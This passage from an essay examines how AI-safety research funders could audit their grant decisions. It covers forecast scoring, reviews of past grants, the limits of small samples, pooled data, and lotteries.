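| Entry | If the funder pays for the first stage | If the funder rejects the proposal |
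|---|---|---|
| Forecast that someone can check soon | 22% that at least 26 of the 40 predictions are right by the end of next year | 22% that they would be, if someone else paid for the test |
| Forecast of final success | 3% | 3%, if someone else paid for the whole project |
| Forecast about other money | 10% that another funder would have paid | 10% that another funder pays within a year |
| Main reason | A cheap test could raise the chance of success to 11% | Other proposals offer more for the money |
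| Dissent | One reviewer puts success at 1.8% and doubts that goals form regularly | One reviewer would have paid for the test |

The funder should record its main reason for rejecting a proposal and make clear whether it doubts the agenda or just couldn't judge it. Dissenters should write down their own probability estimates before the group settles on one, so the funder can see after a few years whose objections tended to be right.

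Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has kept part of such a record. Its grant write-ups have an optional section for predictions, each with a probability, a deadline and space for a later score. But according to Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022), these predictions enter a database only after the organisation approves the grant. The database therefore can't show whether Open Philanthropy was right to turn a proposal down.

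A funder can't judge its successes without also examining the proposals it rejected. Suppose it receives 1,000 proposals and funds 100, of which ten succeed. If 45 of the 900 rejected proposals would also have succeeded with funding, the funded proposals succeeded at twice the rate the rejected ones would have, but the funder missed 45 of the 55 good proposals. If 100 of the rejected proposals would have succeeded, the same ten successes would mean the funder did slightly worse than if it had chosen at random.

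Missing data on rejected proposals can also exclude the ones a researcher wants to study. Wang describes how Adrian Barnett and colleagues looked for a link between reviewers' disagreement and later citations. They had results for only the 227 of 2,063 proposals that were funded, and proposals with one enthusiast and several sceptics were the most likely to be missing.

A complete file can reveal unintended influences on funding decisions. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) examined 13,520 funded and unfunded proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The median proposal used about one promotional word, such as "unique" or "revolutionary", in every hundred. Proposals with twice that share had about 46% higher odds of being funded, after adjusting for the applicant's record and other factors. The words may not have persuaded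 anyone, since more novel proposals also used more of them. A funder that marked down promotional language might therefore penalise novelty.

### How well Open Philanthropy's staff predicted

By March 2022 Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants in all its areas, not only AI. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had scored 743 as true or false. Prieto measured their accuracy with the Brier score:

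*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability a forecaster assigned to an event, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, only a little better than always answering 50%.

The staff were mostly well calibrated, meaning events they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. They were weaker at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. This ability, called resolution, can lower a Brier score by up to 0.25, and theirs lowered it by 0.037. Poor calibration raised their score by only about 0.004. Staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, so they could probably do better with more effort, though Prieto wasn't sure this would be worth the time.

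They were overconfident when they felt almost certain. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of these.

The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could have chosen easy questions or interpreted an ambiguous result generously. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because staff were waiting for the grant to come up for renewal. Some predictions were about the funder's own opinion, such as an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, and these can come true even if the research was worthless.

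Scoring is least useful for the forecast that matters most to a speculative agenda, the probability that it succeeds. If a kind of project succeeds 3% of the time, a grantmaker who always forecasts 3% will have an average Brier score of 0.0291, and one who always forecasts 1% will have 0.0295. It would take roughly 2,300 independent projects to detect that difference reliably. But whether the theory of goals is worth $400,000 depends on which forecast is right. Grantmakers should therefore make most of their forecasts about nearer events, such as whether the theory passes its first test. Even these results take time to accumulate. The charity evaluator GiveWell made 660 forecasts about its grants between 2021 and 2023, and only 198 had results when it first reviewed them together.

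### Reviews of alignment grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed two rounds of grants at least two years after the Long-Term Future Fund made them. He searched Google and two forums for each grantee, contacted a few, and judged the results himself. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
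|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30% to 40%. He found it disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. In his table, however, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with little information had also gone well, the figure would be 74%. Even if every verdict is right, 23 grants are so few that a fund with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 29% to 67% could plausibly have produced 11 successes.

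The verdicts also measure success against expectations, not value to alignment. Sempere rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, as more successful than expected because his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. He added that nobody knew whether the videos produced researchers or donors. Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do better. That is useful to know, but funders could easily treat it as a reason never to fund newcomers.

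Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review. One of the fund's managers had said that they were short of time and expected to review past grants mainly when grantees reapplied. A funder that relies on reapplications will learn least about the people who left the field. EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, says in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* that it has since replaced the fund with the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* describes plans for an outside evaluation of the new fund, most likely in early 2027. By then evaluators will be able to examine how the fund chooses grants, but few of those grants will have had time to succeed or fail.

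Manifund's staff have reviewed its regrantors' choices more than once. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a post that also asked for donations, Richardson (2025) described three grants he liked and three he thought suited the programme less well. He judged them partly by results and partly by whether they had gone to early projects that larger funders might miss. One of the three he liked less was $250,000 that a regrantor gave to a project at his own organisation. The regrantor objected that the project had launched only two weeks earlier. That is a fair objection to judging the project's results, but it does not address the conflict of interest.

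A year later, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) listed the programme's biggest successes, with help from an AI model that ranked all the grants. The first was a 2023 grant of $143,000 to Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside a network during training. Timaeus merged into Resolution shortly before Coefficient's $160 million grant. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. Manifund therefore treats its $143,000 as if it had bought shares now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the programme has cost so far.

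The comparison with shares is fragile. If Timaeus deserved less than about 14% of the credit, the grant would not cover the cost of the programme. The calculation also seems to ignore dilution, which shrinks existing stakes when a company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of the three later years, Manifund's stake would be worth about $3.9 million.

A more basic problem is that the calculation measures how much money Timaeus raised later, not how much safer it made AI. Timaeus's founder thinks Manifund's public support helped it win later grants. If so, a regrantor's early choice can look good partly because other funders copied it. The Timaeus grant is decent evidence that a regrantor can find a team before the large funders do, but it doesn't show whether those funders were right about the team.

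The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has built an audit into its system of fast grants. About 40 people, called speculators, each have a budget for recommending grants between the main rounds. In the next round, other grantmakers estimate what each grant was worth, and the speculator's budget changes accordingly. In SFF's example, Alice has $200,000 and spends $50,000 on a grant that the others value at $33,000. The main donor decides how much to put into refilling budgets overall, and in this example the total is three times the estimated value of the grants. Alice therefore gets back $99,000 and ends with $249,000. If the others had valued her grant at $10,000, she would have got back $30,000 and ended with $180,000.

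This is cheap and fast, and the system removes Alice's own estimates if she is also one of the judges. But the judges decide at the next round, long before a speculative agenda could show results, so the audit mostly measures whether they share Alice's taste. A speculator's budget will shrink if they back an agenda the others dislike, even if the agenda later succeeds.

### What small samples can show

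A single funder has too few proposals to detect the kind of penalty on novel work that researchers have found elsewhere. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a funder supports 21.4% of conventional proposals and 19.4% of novel ones, a gap of two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of proposals needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.214 × 0.786 + 0.194 × 0.806) / 0.02² ≈ 6,400.

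That makes 12,800 proposals if half of them are novel. If only a tenth are, the total rises to about 34,000.

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted 37.4% of applications, which implies about 870 applications. At that pace, the fund would have needed nearly 20 years to collect 12,800 applications. If the 870 were split evenly between speculative and other applications, the fund could reliably detect only a gap of about nine percentage points or more. If a tenth were speculative, the gap would have to be about 15 points.

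Even the Novo Nordisk Foundation's files are barely large enough to reveal a small penalty for novelty. Peng and colleagues found no significant link there between a proposal's novelty and its funding, and took this as support for the view that grants favour conventional ideas. A null result can't show that, but it doesn't rule out a small penalty either. A simple comparison of the more novel and less novel halves of their 11,550 usable proposals would miss a gap of 1.5 percentage points in funding rates about 40% of the time.

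Results are even less informative than funding rates when success is rare. The chance that 30 independent grants all fail is 40% (0.97³⁰) if each has a 3% chance of success, and 86% if each has a 0.5% chance. A funder that initially thought these two success rates equally likely should still give the 3% rate a 32% chance after 30 failures. At that rate, it would need to make 99 grants to have a 95% chance of at least one success, which would cost about $40 million at $400,000 each.

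A funder can learn even less from a run of failures if the grants share an assumption, because they can all fail if that assumption is false. *Review of past grants*, an outsider's criticism of a $100,000 grant for a video game, makes a reasonable case for a full evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund, but one bad grant is no evidence that a fund takes too much risk.

### Audits that are still feasible

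Funders could pool their data. Manifund's Trace database already covers more than 4,500 AI safety grants from over 700 funders, totaling $2.8 billion. Anyone can download it, and it labels its own estimates (*Announcing Trace*). A researcher could use it to count how many funders support each agenda, or how often a first small grant leads to a larger one. But Trace has gaps. Manifund (2026) points out that Coefficient's public database, one of Trace's sources, doesn't include the grant to Resolution.

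Trace, however, lists grants but not rejections. If five funders that each receive 600 applications a year shared anonymous records of all their decisions, they would reach 12,800 applications in a little over four years. Many researchers send the same proposal to several funders, so the number of separate proposals would be smaller. The funders would also have to agree on what counts as speculative.

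Random draws near the cut-off need far fewer proposals, because the funder looks for a larger effect. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is trying a partial lottery for three years on grants that make up about 10% of its research project funding, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*. If an alignment funder expects half of the winners, but only a fifth of the losers, to produce something that a specialist finds useful within two years, it would need about 36 of each to detect the difference. It could collect these over a few rounds. The funder can also check whether winners with higher scores did better than other winners, to learn whether reviewers' scores predict results near the cut-off.

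A funder can use blind re-review to test its final decisions as well as its first screen, without waiting for results. It should leave out any project that has since become well known. Small numbers are a problem here too. If the funder accepted 20 of 40 old proposals and new reviewers pick their own best 20, agreement of anywhere between 35% and 65% is consistent with picking at random. Even if the new reviewers clearly prefer the speculative proposals that were rejected, they could be too generous, rather than the old reviewers having been too harsh.

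A funder can also ask rejected applicants, two years later, whether they did the work, who paid for it and what they found. Missing replies would make the results uncertain. If the funder emails 100 people, 40 reply and 12 of those did the work, the true share of the 100 who did it could be anywhere from 12% to 72%. Asking on the original application form for permission to follow up, and paying people a little to reply, would narrow the range.

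### Cost, privacy and legible work

Writing a full record for every application would take too long. A funder with 800 applications could write full records for the 100 or so on its shortlist and a random tenth of the rest, and one line for each of the others. At 20 minutes per full record and one minute per line, this would take roughly 70 hours, and the random sample would let the funder estimate what happened to the other early rejections.

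Publishing the results is harder. Sempere shared his verdicts on individual grantees with some of the fund's managers but kept most of them private, because a mistaken verdict could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk. In the period Bergal and colleagues cover, 52 grantees, whose grants totalled $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. The Long-Term Future Fund partly solved this problem for its closest decisions by publishing fictionalised versions of proposals it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Donors do benefit from some openness. Oliver Habryka, who helped design SFF's system, told Manifund's Austin Chen that GiveWell probably won Dustin Moskovitz's trust partly because outsiders could follow its reasoning.

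An audit can also push a funder towards work whose success is easy for outsiders to recognise. When Sempere found nothing online about a grantee, he first assumed the project had failed. After following up, he learned that some of these grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. Suppose experimental and theoretical grants both succeed 30% of the time, but an auditor recognises 90% of the experimental successes and only half of the theoretical ones. The audit would report success rates of 27% and 15%, and a funder that set its grantmakers' budgets by those figures would soon fund fewer theorists. To avoid this, auditors should treat "very little information" as a separate category from failure, as Sempere did, and ask a specialist to read whatever the theorists wrote before recording a verdict.
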